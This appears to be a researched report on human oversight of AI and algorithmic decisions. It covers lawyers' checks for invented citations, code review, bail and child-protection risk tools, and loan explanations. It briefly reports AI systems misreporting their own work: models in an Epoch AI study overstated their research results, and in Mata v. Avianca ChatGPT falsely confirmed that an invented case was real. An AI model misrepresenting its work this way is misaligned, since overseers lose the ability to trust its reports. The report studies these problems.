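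(1 − *q*·e^(−*t*)) · *C* / (*t* + *t*₀)

More checking makes each task more likely to be right but leaves time for fewer tasks. The best amount of checking, *t*, satisfies *q*·e^(−*t*)·(*t* + *t*₀ + 1) = 1, where *q* is the AI's error rate. Once *q* falls to 1/(1 + *t*₀), it is best not to check at all.

A worker who knows the AI's error rate, *q*, never does worse with a better AI. But workers have to guess how well an AI performs on their own kind of task, and they may guess too high. In the model, *q* equals e^(−α*s*), where *s* is the AI's scale and α measures how well scale translates into success. A worker who believes α is twice its true value will think the error rate is *q*². To that worker, an AI that is wrong 60% of the time seems to be wrong 36% of the time, and one that is wrong 44% of the time seems to be wrong 19% of the time.

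The table applies these formulas to a 40-hour week in which each task takes an hour to set up and 15 minutes of checking would correct 63% of errors. In the first row the AI is useless and the worker does everything.

| AI's true error rate | Minutes of checking per task, accurate belief | Tasks right per week | Minutes of checking per task, overrated AI | Tasks right per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
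| 100% | 29 | 23 | 29 | 23 |
| 60% | 20 | 25 | 11 | 24 |
| 44% | 14 | 27 | 0 | 22 |
| 20% | 0 | 32 | 0 | 32 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 60% to 44%, the worker who overrates it stops checking. Correct tasks fall from 24 to 22 a week, fewer than the worker would complete correctly with no AI, and wrong tasks rise from about 10 to about 18. Qi and Wang prove that this happens whenever the overestimate exceeds a threshold that depends on the set-up time. The harm occurs while the AI still makes enough errors to be worth checking but the worker thinks it doesn't. If the AI keeps improving, the worker's trust eventually becomes justified. A worker who underrates the AI wastes time on needless checks, but a better AI never makes that worker's results worse.

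The model probably understates the harm of errors in law or medicine because it treats a wrong result as worthless, when a brief that cites an invented case is worse than no brief. The model also assumes that errors are equally easy to find however rare they become. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on supervising AI in high-risk work, points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so checking a highly accurate system may take more effort than checking a less accurate one.

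Checking less is sometimes reasonable. In Lijo's model, the worker also counts the time lost to errors that get through. If finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and missing it loses someone 600 minutes later, checking saves time overall as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, a worker with accurate beliefs saves time by checking less as the AI improves, while the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. A worker who believes the AI is ten times more accurate than it really is saves about 12 minutes per draft, but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 0.85%, an organisation would have to check 352 drafts thoroughly and find no errors in any of them.

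Work can also get worse when workers judge the AI correctly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes that an employer loses more from a failed task than the worker does. A worker who is poor at finding errors may then reasonably hand the AI a task they used to do well, because the saved effort outweighs their own share of the loss. A more capable AI makes this more tempting. The paper applies its model to one clinician's readings of 38 X-ray cases. With the AI, the clinician took about a third less time but matched the experts on every finding in 15 cases (39.5%), compared with 17 (44.7%) alone. This difference illustrates the pattern but is too small to establish it.

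Paying people for accurate results is an expensive way to keep them checking AI work. Suppose that checking takes effort that a worker values at $5 and catches half of the AI's errors. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, checking makes the result right in an extra 5% of cases, so the bonus for a right result must be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, the bonus must be at least $1,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves in general that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. An employer who can observe the checking itself, for example by planting known errors, can reward that instead.

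### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It had 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,334 by November 23, 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee counts 100 suspected or confirmed cases in the United Kingdom.

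With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case in his database only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The database therefore omits false citations that lawyers catch before filing and those that nobody notices, so its case count cannot show what share of AI errors lawyers catch. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

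The number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases from recent months. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. That is over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so he seems to have found the extra cases later. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that legal hallucination rates have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next, which also casts some doubt on Charlotin's explanation.

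Lawyers' errors may also be shifting toward kinds that courts are less likely to notice. Hicks describes tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Those decisions were real, so a lawyer who looked them up would have found them.

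Each kind of mistake in an AI-drafted brief needs a different check. A free lookup tool can show whether a cited case exists, but this catches only the best-known mistake, invented cases. A citator, a database that tracks how later courts treated a decision, can show whether the case is still good law. Someone has to read the case to learn whether it supports the argument. A lawyer has to know the client's position well to notice a needless concession, and gaining that knowledge is much of the work of writing the brief.

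Lawyers who use specialised legal software may still need these checks more than they expect. Tools that retrieve real documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Charlotin's database includes lawyers who filed invented cases after using products from the legal publisher LexisNexis.

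The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, began when a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. A colleague signed the resulting brief without checking the citations. The airline's lawyers could not find several of the cases, and the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce them. The lawyer who had done the research asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. The two lawyers then gave the court extracts from the supposed decisions, also written by ChatGPT. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000. Asking ChatGPT to check its own output had missed the error that the airline's lawyers found by looking for the cases elsewhere.

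Involving a second lawyer often adds little protection against AI errors. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware case in which three lawyers were responsible for a 2025 brief with invented authorities. The local counsel accepted responsibility for its errors but said he had received it at the last minute. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge found that all three had broken professional rules, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only the other two. The leniency is understandable, but a lawyer who receives a brief just before the deadline cannot check it properly, even if he accepts responsibility for it.

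Courts punish dishonesty about an invented case more severely than the failure to check. The Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer on November 24, 2026, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). She was dishonest about four invented cases, but she also neglected clients' affairs and made other false statements to courts, so her suspension does not show the usual penalty for a bad citation.

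### California's law on lawyers' use of AI

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 574, which forbids lawyers to "delegate the practice of law" to generative AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes the bill as a response to a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on AI's mistakes. According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct its errors, and must tell the court when they have used AI in a document they submit. A responsible lawyer must also have "personally verified" every citation in a court filing. On California's usual timetable, the law will take effect on January 1, 2027.

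The law does not define "delegate", which Artificial Lawyer criticises in *California SB 574* (2026). In *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), the Governor of California describes the ban as applying to lawyers who fully hand over core work such as drafting briefs or providing legal judgement. A lawyer who files a chatbot's brief unread has plainly done that. It is less clear whether a lawyer who asks for a complete draft and spends ten minutes on it has done so.

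Lawmakers also weakened the rule on citations by removing the words "read and" from an earlier requirement that a lawyer have "personally read and verified" each one, as Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* shows. A lawyer might now argue that it is enough to confirm in a database that a case exists, although only reading the case would reveal that it does not support the argument. The general duty to verify AI output should still cover that mistake, but it requires only "reasonable steps".

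The existing procedure for sanctioning false citations gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw or correct a filing after someone challenges it. A lawyer can therefore file an unchecked brief, wait for an objection, and avoid sanctions under that procedure by correcting the brief in time, though other rules may still apply. The procedure also normally makes a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, which gives firms a reason to allow enough time for checking.

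Wayne Stacy of the Berkeley Center for Law and Technology calls SB 574 largely "duplicative" of existing ethics rules. Holland & Hart's *Do lawyers need an AI law?* concedes some of this but argues that those rules vary by court and bar association, while a statute is uniform and easier to enforce. Both points seem right. Lawyers had a duty to check their citations before ChatGPT existed, and SB 574 makes that duty more explicit but doesn't make the checking any faster.

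### Reviewing AI-written code

Engineers have an advantage over lawyers because they can run the work and see what happens. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes errors such as calling a software library that does not exist, which will usually make a program fail as soon as someone tries to build it. But a security flaw may cause no visible failure until an attacker finds it. The same study found that AI models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than human developers in Python, but about 22,000 more in Java. An engineer who learned to trust AI on Python code could easily trust it too much on Java.

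Many teams now use AI to review code as well as to write it. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) tests AI reviewers on 584 code changes, each with one known defect. The best reviewers catch about a third of the defects, and the paper concludes that AI should assist human reviewers rather than decide which changes to accept. The result does not show how well people would do on the same changes. An AI model also chose which defects a reviewer could reasonably detect, and it may have excluded some that a person would have caught.

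If the AI reviewer catches a third of the defects and an engineer catches half of the rest, two-thirds of the defects never reach users. This assumes the engineer checks as carefully as before. An engineer who thinks the AI has already caught most problems has a reason to check less carefully, like the worker who overrates the AI in Qi and Wang's model.

Engineers can misjudge how much time AI saves them, even after using it. In a 2025 randomised experiment by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced open-source developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took 19% longer with the tools, yet still believed afterwards that the tools had saved them time. Today's tools are far better than the early-2025 tools in that experiment, so the slowdown is out of date. Developers may still misjudge the time saved, because the time they spend writing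 prompts, waiting for output and correcting it is scattered through the day and easy to overlook.

The volume of AI-written code also limits review. The payments company Stripe uses a system called Minions that produces more than 1,300 code changes a week for human approval, according to an InfoQ report cited in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). If an engineer spent half an hour on each, the reviews would occupy about 16 people full-time. According to the book, the number of changes doesn't measure how closely anyone reviews them, how many defects get through, or whether the reviewers ever change the outcome. A company could learn more by counting the changes its engineers reject and the defects users later find.

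Reviewers can become more careful and still let through more errors in total if the volume of work grows quickly enough. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications it receives, so the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

A complete record of an AI agent's work makes it possible to find errors, but reviewers still have to pick them out from all the steps that went well. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to check the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. The standard display listed each of the agent's steps along with summaries, but participants still missed small errors with large consequences.

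*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* objects that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". It recommends making it easier to verify work than to accept it uncritically, and cites studies in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. The same advice suits lawyers, since a draft that links each claim to the relevant passage of a decision takes less time to check than one with only citations. But researchers have rarely tested whether findings about people reviewing single suggestions also apply to people reviewing an agent's work.

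### Experts' judgements of AI research

Research is even harder to review, because often nobody yet knows the right answer, and even an answer that experts have worked out may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but the human solutions turned out to contain the errors.

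Only one of the model's final answers was wrong, so when the model and the experts disagreed, the experts were wrong more often than the model. A reviewer who rejected every answer that differed from the reference solution would have thrown out several correct results to catch one mistake. With an AI this accurate, a disagreement is a reason to recheck both answers. Rechecking was possible here because the problems were well defined and a physicist could go through the derivation line by line.

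An AI's account of its own research is a poor substitute for the underlying results. Epoch AI (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, but their write-ups overstated the results. Epoch could detect this because it had measured the gains and could compare them with the human method's. An expert given only the write-ups might have had to repeat costly experiments to discover the exaggeration.

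Experts can reject an AI's research even when the technical work is complete. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human researchers had already answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both results. Code that runs and a finished paper are therefore weak evidence that the research is good. The rejections suggest that people who know a question closely can recognise weak research despite a polished presentation, but two cases cannot show how often they would also reject sound work, and researchers may prefer their own approach. Such reviewers are also scarce, because an organisation that uses AI to save research time will seldom have anyone who has already answered the same question.

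## When overrides improve decisions: evidence from child protection and the courts

Experiments with planted errors show whether professionals notice bad advice, but not what they do about it at work, where a family or a defendant bears the consequences. Researchers have studied real decisions at child-protection hotlines and in bail courts. Hotline workers in one county seem to have corrected many of a scoring tool's errors, but most judges in one city's bail court made worse decisions than the court's tool would have made alone.

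### How the Allegheny tool scores a call

Workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect need an investigation. They hear the caller's account and can look up the family in county databases, which hold hundreds of items on past child-welfare cases, criminal justice, public benefits and behavioural health. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses these records into a risk score.

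The tool uses two statistical models trained on calls from 2010 to 2014. One estimates the probability that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other the probability that someone will report the child again. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest score any child in the family receives on either model.

The tool labels a call "mandatory screen-in" when any child's placement score is 18 or more. A worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen out a labeled call, or close it without an investigation. The label depends only on the placement model, so a family that scores 19 because another report is likely may have no label.

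The tool changed which families the county investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers screened in about 45% of calls both before and after the launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among calls that qualified for the label under the researchers' recalculated scores. Workers still screened out about a third of the calls that displayed the label.

### A fault that displayed the wrong scores

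Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool was using faulty data. Live database queries sometimes returned zeros, so the models could score a family with a long history as if it had little or none. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Workers often chose correctly despite seeing the wrong score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. If they had relied on the displayed score alone, the two rates would have been the same. The investigations also seem to have been justified, because after visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

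The workers also overrode 43% of the labels displayed by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They investigated 57% of the calls with these mistaken labels, compared with 66% of all calls that displayed the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues' later, extended analysis of 10,946 calls made after the launch shows how little evidence there is on mistaken labels.

| | Label displayed | Label not displayed |
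|---|---|---|
| **Call should have had the label** | 891 | 1,958 |
| **Call should not have had the label** | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault removed more than two-thirds of the labels that should have appeared but added only 41 that should not have, so the study has plenty of evidence on omission errors and very little on commission errors. The 57% figure comes from the earlier analysis, which used a slightly different sample, but it is probably based on similarly few calls. With 41 calls, chance could move the rate by about 15 percentage points in either direction, so the gap between 57% and 66% is weak evidence that workers recognised mistaken labels.

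The extended analysis suggests that mistaken labels misled some workers. After adjusting for the type of allegation, the month and the individual worker, the researchers found that workers were more likely to investigate a wrongly labelled call than a similar unlabelled one. These investigations were also less likely to lead to services for the family. Neither result met the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, and they describe the pattern as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

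This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a mistaken label can make workers more likely to investigate a low-risk family, though still less likely than they are to investigate a high-risk one. The data cannot show why the label had this effect. Some workers may have believed it, while others may have doubted it but preferred not to ask a supervisor for approval.

The fault was also fairly easy to work around. The score was off by more than five points in only 10% of cases. Workers could still see the correct records in the county's databases, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone hired after 2016 might have relied on the score more. The data end in December 2017, so they do not show how workers use the tool today.

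The fault was not random either, since the researchers could partly predict the size of the error from the features of a case. Families with wrong scores may therefore have differed from the rest in ways that workers would have noticed anyway. The later decisions to open cases partly address this problem by suggesting that the families whose scores were too low did need more help, but those decisions exist only for families that workers chose to investigate.

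A correctly calculated score can still be a bad guide to whether a family needs a visit. Workers may have overridden some correct labels in cases where an investigation would have been pointless, so the study cannot show whether their overrides met the break-even condition.

The workers' discretion kept the racial gap in investigation rates smaller than it would have been under full automation. With the tool in use, they investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls, a gap of 9 points, the same as before the launch. If the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest displayed scores, the rates would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 points.

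### A randomised trial of a voluntary tool

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county, where social workers review calls in teams of about five. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households to have their scores either available to the team or hidden throughout the trial. The trial covered 4,681 children.

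The Colorado tool also gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the probability that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. A score of 15 meant a probability of about 14%, and a score of 20 meant about 48%. The model used the family's history but not the new allegation. The teams knew this, and their training included examples in which the allegation mattered more than the score. No label or approval rule applied, and consulting the tool was optional. The teams still recorded the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

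Children whose scores were available went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 3 fewer per 100 children. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower for these children (p = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the index. All six were less common, though none of the differences was significant on its own. The trial found no clear effect on new reports or on removals from home. The results are encouraging evidence that the tool protected children, but a larger trial could easily find a smaller effect.

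The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing better among families with similar scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it did not. The investigators did not see the score, so they probably did not find more injuries just by looking harder. The teams were not following the score, since they investigated about 30% of calls with or without it, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children.

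Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to think about the new allegation. Teams with the score wrote more often about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Almost all of the benefit came from complicated calls, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

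### Simulating greater reliance on the algorithm

The trial compared teams with and without the tool. It did not include a group in which the algorithm made the decisions, because the law requires some investigations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills used simulations to estimate what would have happened if the teams had relied on the algorithm more.

The researchers first imagined that the county investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. For children whose scores had been hidden, they compared the teams' actual decisions with those the algorithm would have made. Where the two agreed, the hospital records already showed the outcome. If a team had investigated a child whom the algorithm would have skipped, the researchers assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the visit, which favours the algorithm. If a team had skipped a child whom the algorithm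 would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped.

Even with this generous treatment, the algorithm alone did no better than the teams that had used the score. The teams' results were slightly better under realistic assumptions about the benefit of a visit, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The simulated algorithm would also have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the teams did without it.

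A second simulation tested a rule requiring an investigation for the highest scores, similar to Allegheny's label. When the score was hidden, uninvestigated children who scored 20 later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average, so the rule might have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, the figure was only 0.1. They had apparently already found most of the children the rule would have caught, so it would have added many investigations for little benefit. The comparison is imprecise (p = 0.070), and it assumes that workers would have used the score just as thoughtfully if a rule had accompanied it.

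The trial belongs to a research programme co-led by the tool's developer, Rhema Vaithianathan, although the hospital records it used were independent of the child-protection agency. The trial's results may also depend on group discussion, which many agencies do not use for these decisions.

### Comparing bail judges with an algorithm

Judges can also correct faulty advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier study of Maryland courts, where human calculation errors had made some sentencing recommendations wrong. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but went along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences. A judge can check a sentence calculation against the rules, which isn't possible with a prediction about a defendant's behaviour. Such a prediction can be checked only after the defendant has had a chance to prove it wrong.

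Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied the risk predictions given to bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, the judges see two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detaining defendants with the highest arrest score, who make up about 16% of cases. Judges may override it for any reason. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

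Strict judges see less misconduct simply because they release fewer defendants, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, the benchmark was the misconduct that would have occurred had the court released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge would match the benchmark if their overrides only made them more or less lenient, and would do worse if they picked the wrong people to release.

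This benchmark requires outcomes that nobody observed. Judges detained some low-scoring defendants, so nobody knows whether those defendants would have missed court or been arrested if released. If the researchers had used only the released defendants, they might have underestimated the low-scoring group's risk, because judges may have detained its most dangerous members.

The researchers solved this problem by using the court's rotating shifts. Chance largely determined which judge people arrested at a similar time saw, so each judge dealt with a similar mix of defendants. When a judge released nearly all defendants below a given score, almost all of that group's outcomes were known. The researchers plotted each of the 62 judges' release rates for the group against the misconduct rate among those released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%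 to estimate the misconduct rate if the court had released the whole group.

This estimate was 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants. The researchers repeated the calculation at other score thresholds to get a benchmark for every judge's release rate.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same share of defendants at random.

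A judge can do worse than chance only by detaining people who are safer, on average, than those released. The overall figures suggest that this happened. The court released about 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released missed court or were arrested. The estimated rate for all defendants, had everyone been released, is 14.7%, which implies a rate of about 9% for those detained. The 9% figure is rough, because a small error in the 14.7% estimate would change it considerably. Releasing everyone would have lowered the rate of misconduct among released defendants but raised the total from about 13 to 15 cases per 100 defendants.

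The findings depend heavily on the judges' near-random assignment and on the extended lines. Without them, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious analysis, which extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants, still put the share at 87% or more. The estimate that 69% did worse than chance is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. Judges who did worse than the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do so in the second half, so the pattern is unlikely to be just bad luck.

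### What the better judges did differently

The 10% of judges who outperformed the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. Years of experience made no significant difference, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

Angelova and colleagues traced the difference to private information, meaning anything the judge knew that the algorithm did not use. They built a model that predicted each group's decisions from only the information the algorithm used. If the judges had followed those predictions, the two groups would have had nearly identical misconduct rates, slightly higher than the algorithm's. Private information led the better judges to do better than their predicted decisions and the others to do worse.

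Every judge received much of this information in the same report. The weaker judges were much less likely to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted risk particularly well. They gave too little weight to warning signs noted by court staff, such as a threat to the community, which did predict misconduct. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats this as suggestive evidence that the better judges are more skilled at picking out relevant signals, but cautions that 62 judges is a small sample.

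The weaker judges also reacted to unrelated cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points over the next few shifts. The better judges' rate showed no such fall. In a survey, the weaker judges said they gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges said they gave more to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's ability to pay bail.

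Private information is therefore a good reason to override only if it predicts the outcome and the professional gives it the right weight. A judge who has met hundreds of defendants may believe that those with out-of-state addresses are more dangerous, but acting on that belief may make the judge's decisions worse.

### Overrides that have little to do with accuracy

Judges may also follow or reject advice for reasons unrelated to what they know. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations for leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. For instance, a judge who followed the algorithm has some protection from criticism if a released defendant commits a crime.

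Judges may also apply their discretion unequally. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges in Kentucky ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants, which widened the racial gap in pretrial release. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the tool's scores differently for Black and other children.

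Some people override an algorithm to look more capable. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, asked 220 online participants to identify blurred images with an AI's help. Half of them expected a short video call at the end, in which a researcher would review how much they had used the AI. The review could not affect their pay, but they followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. The participants were not professionals, but a judge or social worker has a reputation among colleagues to protect and may feel this pressure more strongly.

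There is little randomised evidence on how risk scores change judges' decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score, in a randomised experiment. Giving the court the score seemed to widen an existing gap in how men and women were treated, and had little effect on racial differences. Grimon and Mills note that the experiment covered only one judge, so the results may reflect that judge's habits.

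The experiment also showed that the score's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a new crime is much more harmful than an unnecessary detention. Whether a lenient override corrects an error therefore depends partly on how one weighs those harms. Angelova and colleagues avoided this problem by holding each judge's release rate fixed, so their results show which judges chose the wrong defendants to release, but not whether the court released too many or too few.

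### What makes an override corrective

The child-protection and bail studies conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. The Colorado trial compared people with and without a tool, while Angelova and colleagues compared people who had a tool with the tool alone. A tool can improve people's decisions even if they would do better still by always following it. *Man and machine* describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which people who received an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than people without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm.

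The hotline workers nevertheless had an advantage over the judges. They had heard or read a new allegation that the score did not include, and the Allegheny workers could also see the records the tool had misread. The judges made most of their decisions from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. They had some private information, but little chance to test it by asking questions.

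It also helps if professionals know what the algorithm leaves out. A social worker who sees that a parent has several earlier reports might raise the risk above the score, without realising that the score already includes them. The Colorado teams had been trained to understand that the score covered only history, so they could concentrate on whether the new allegation changed the risk. Almog suggests that this training, along with managers' encouragement to consult the tool, may explain why the teams did better than professionals in other studies.

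Feedback could teach professionals which of their reasons for overriding are good, but bail judges receive very little. If a judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble, nobody finds out. If a released defendant is arrested again, the case usually goes to a different judge. Judges therefore mostly see other judges' failures, and the weaker judges reacted to those by detaining more people. A hotline worker can learn what an investigator found, but may learn that closing a call was a mistake only if somebody reports the family again.

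None of these studies tested whether better feedback improves overrides, and such feedback would be hard to provide. A court could tell each judge how the defendants they released compared with those the algorithm would have released at the same release rate. But the judges in the bail study averaged about 600 cases each over more than three years, and Angelova and colleagues still considered most of the individual estimates too imprecise to reliably identify which judges were doing well. Raw outcomes would not be enough either. The physicians tested by Vinas and colleagues saw 60 immediate results and still misjudged a treatment because they did not make the right comparisons.

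Finally, an override can be called corrective only if people agree on what the decision should achieve. Bail judges in the city had the narrow legal task of releasing most defendants while limiting missed court dates and new arrests. The algorithm predicted the same two outcomes, so the researchers could fairly call a judge's choices better or worse. They also checked whether the weaker judges were simply more concerned about serious crimes. Most judges still did worse than the algorithm when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

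Child-protection workers must do more than predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home. The law may require them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history and a low score. It may also give them no grounds to investigate a high-scoring family if the caller describes nothing that counts as abuse or neglect. Another investigation may also do little good, since 30% of the Colorado children with the highest score had already had one in the previous year. A worker who closes a high-scoring call for either reason may accept the algorithm's prediction that the child is at high risk, but an agency that graded its staff on how well they predicted removals would record the decision as a mistake.

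## Whether professionals can explain their final decisions

A social worker who closes a high-scoring call for a good reason needs to be able to state that reason, or a reviewer will see only that the decision departed from the score. The explanation needed depends on who is asking. An engineer checking the model wants a different explanation from a supervisor checking the worker, and the family may want another.

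### Four explanations of one refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $15,000 loan. A model estimates a 14% chance that she will fail to repay. The bank's limit is 10%, so the software recommends refusal. A loan officer opens the file, agrees and turns her down. Anyone who asks for an explanation could mean one of four things.

| Explanation | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
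| The system's explanation | How did the model produce its output? | A bankruptcy two years ago and high credit card balances pushed the estimate above 10% |
| The professional's reason | Why did the officer accept the recommendation? | She had nine more files to finish, and the model is usually right |
| The justification | Do the facts and the bank's lending rules support a refusal? | Doubtful, because the bankruptcy followed a hospital bill and the applicant has paid on time ever since |
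| The notice | What can the bank tell the applicant? | "Recent bankruptcy" and "high card balances", but not the model's formula |

Having one of these does not provide the others. The bank's engineers could trace the 14% to every item of data and still not know why the officer accepted it. The officer could honestly cite her workload, which would explain her decision but not justify it. If the applicant had overstated her income and nobody had noticed, that fact could justify the decision even though it played no part in it. The notice is accurate, but the applicant would not learn from it that nobody had considered the hospital bill.

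The system's explanation can still help the professional form a reason for the decision. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophy paper about healthcare, argues that practitioners need to understand how a model reached its recommendation before they can decide whether to keep or change their own judgement. In the loan case, an officer who learned that the bankruptcy had raised the estimate would know what to ask the applicant about, but she would have to decide for herself how much a bankruptcy caused by illness matters.

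### Bankers who explain refusals they did not make

Some workers have to explain decisions they did not make. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces about the decision software they used. Six were doctors, five were bank employees and five worked with scheduling, hiring or planning systems. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and included a demonstration of the software.

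The researchers describe three roles for AI. As an assistant, it advises a worker who makes the decision and is responsible for it, as with the doctors. As an arbiter, it makes a decision that the worker must explain to someone else, as in the banks. As a manager, it directs the work or makes recommendations that staff are expected to follow.

The bank employees passed on the decisions of automated underwriting systems, which approve or refuse loans. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one banker said. A loan officer complained that his system returned only results such as "no" and "refer with caution". When one of two friends in similar circumstances got a loan and the other did not, he could only say "I don't know man, I'm sorry". Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed medical-insurance problems or natural disasters. They thought the system had not accounted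 for these circumstances, but they had little opportunity to record them or change the result.

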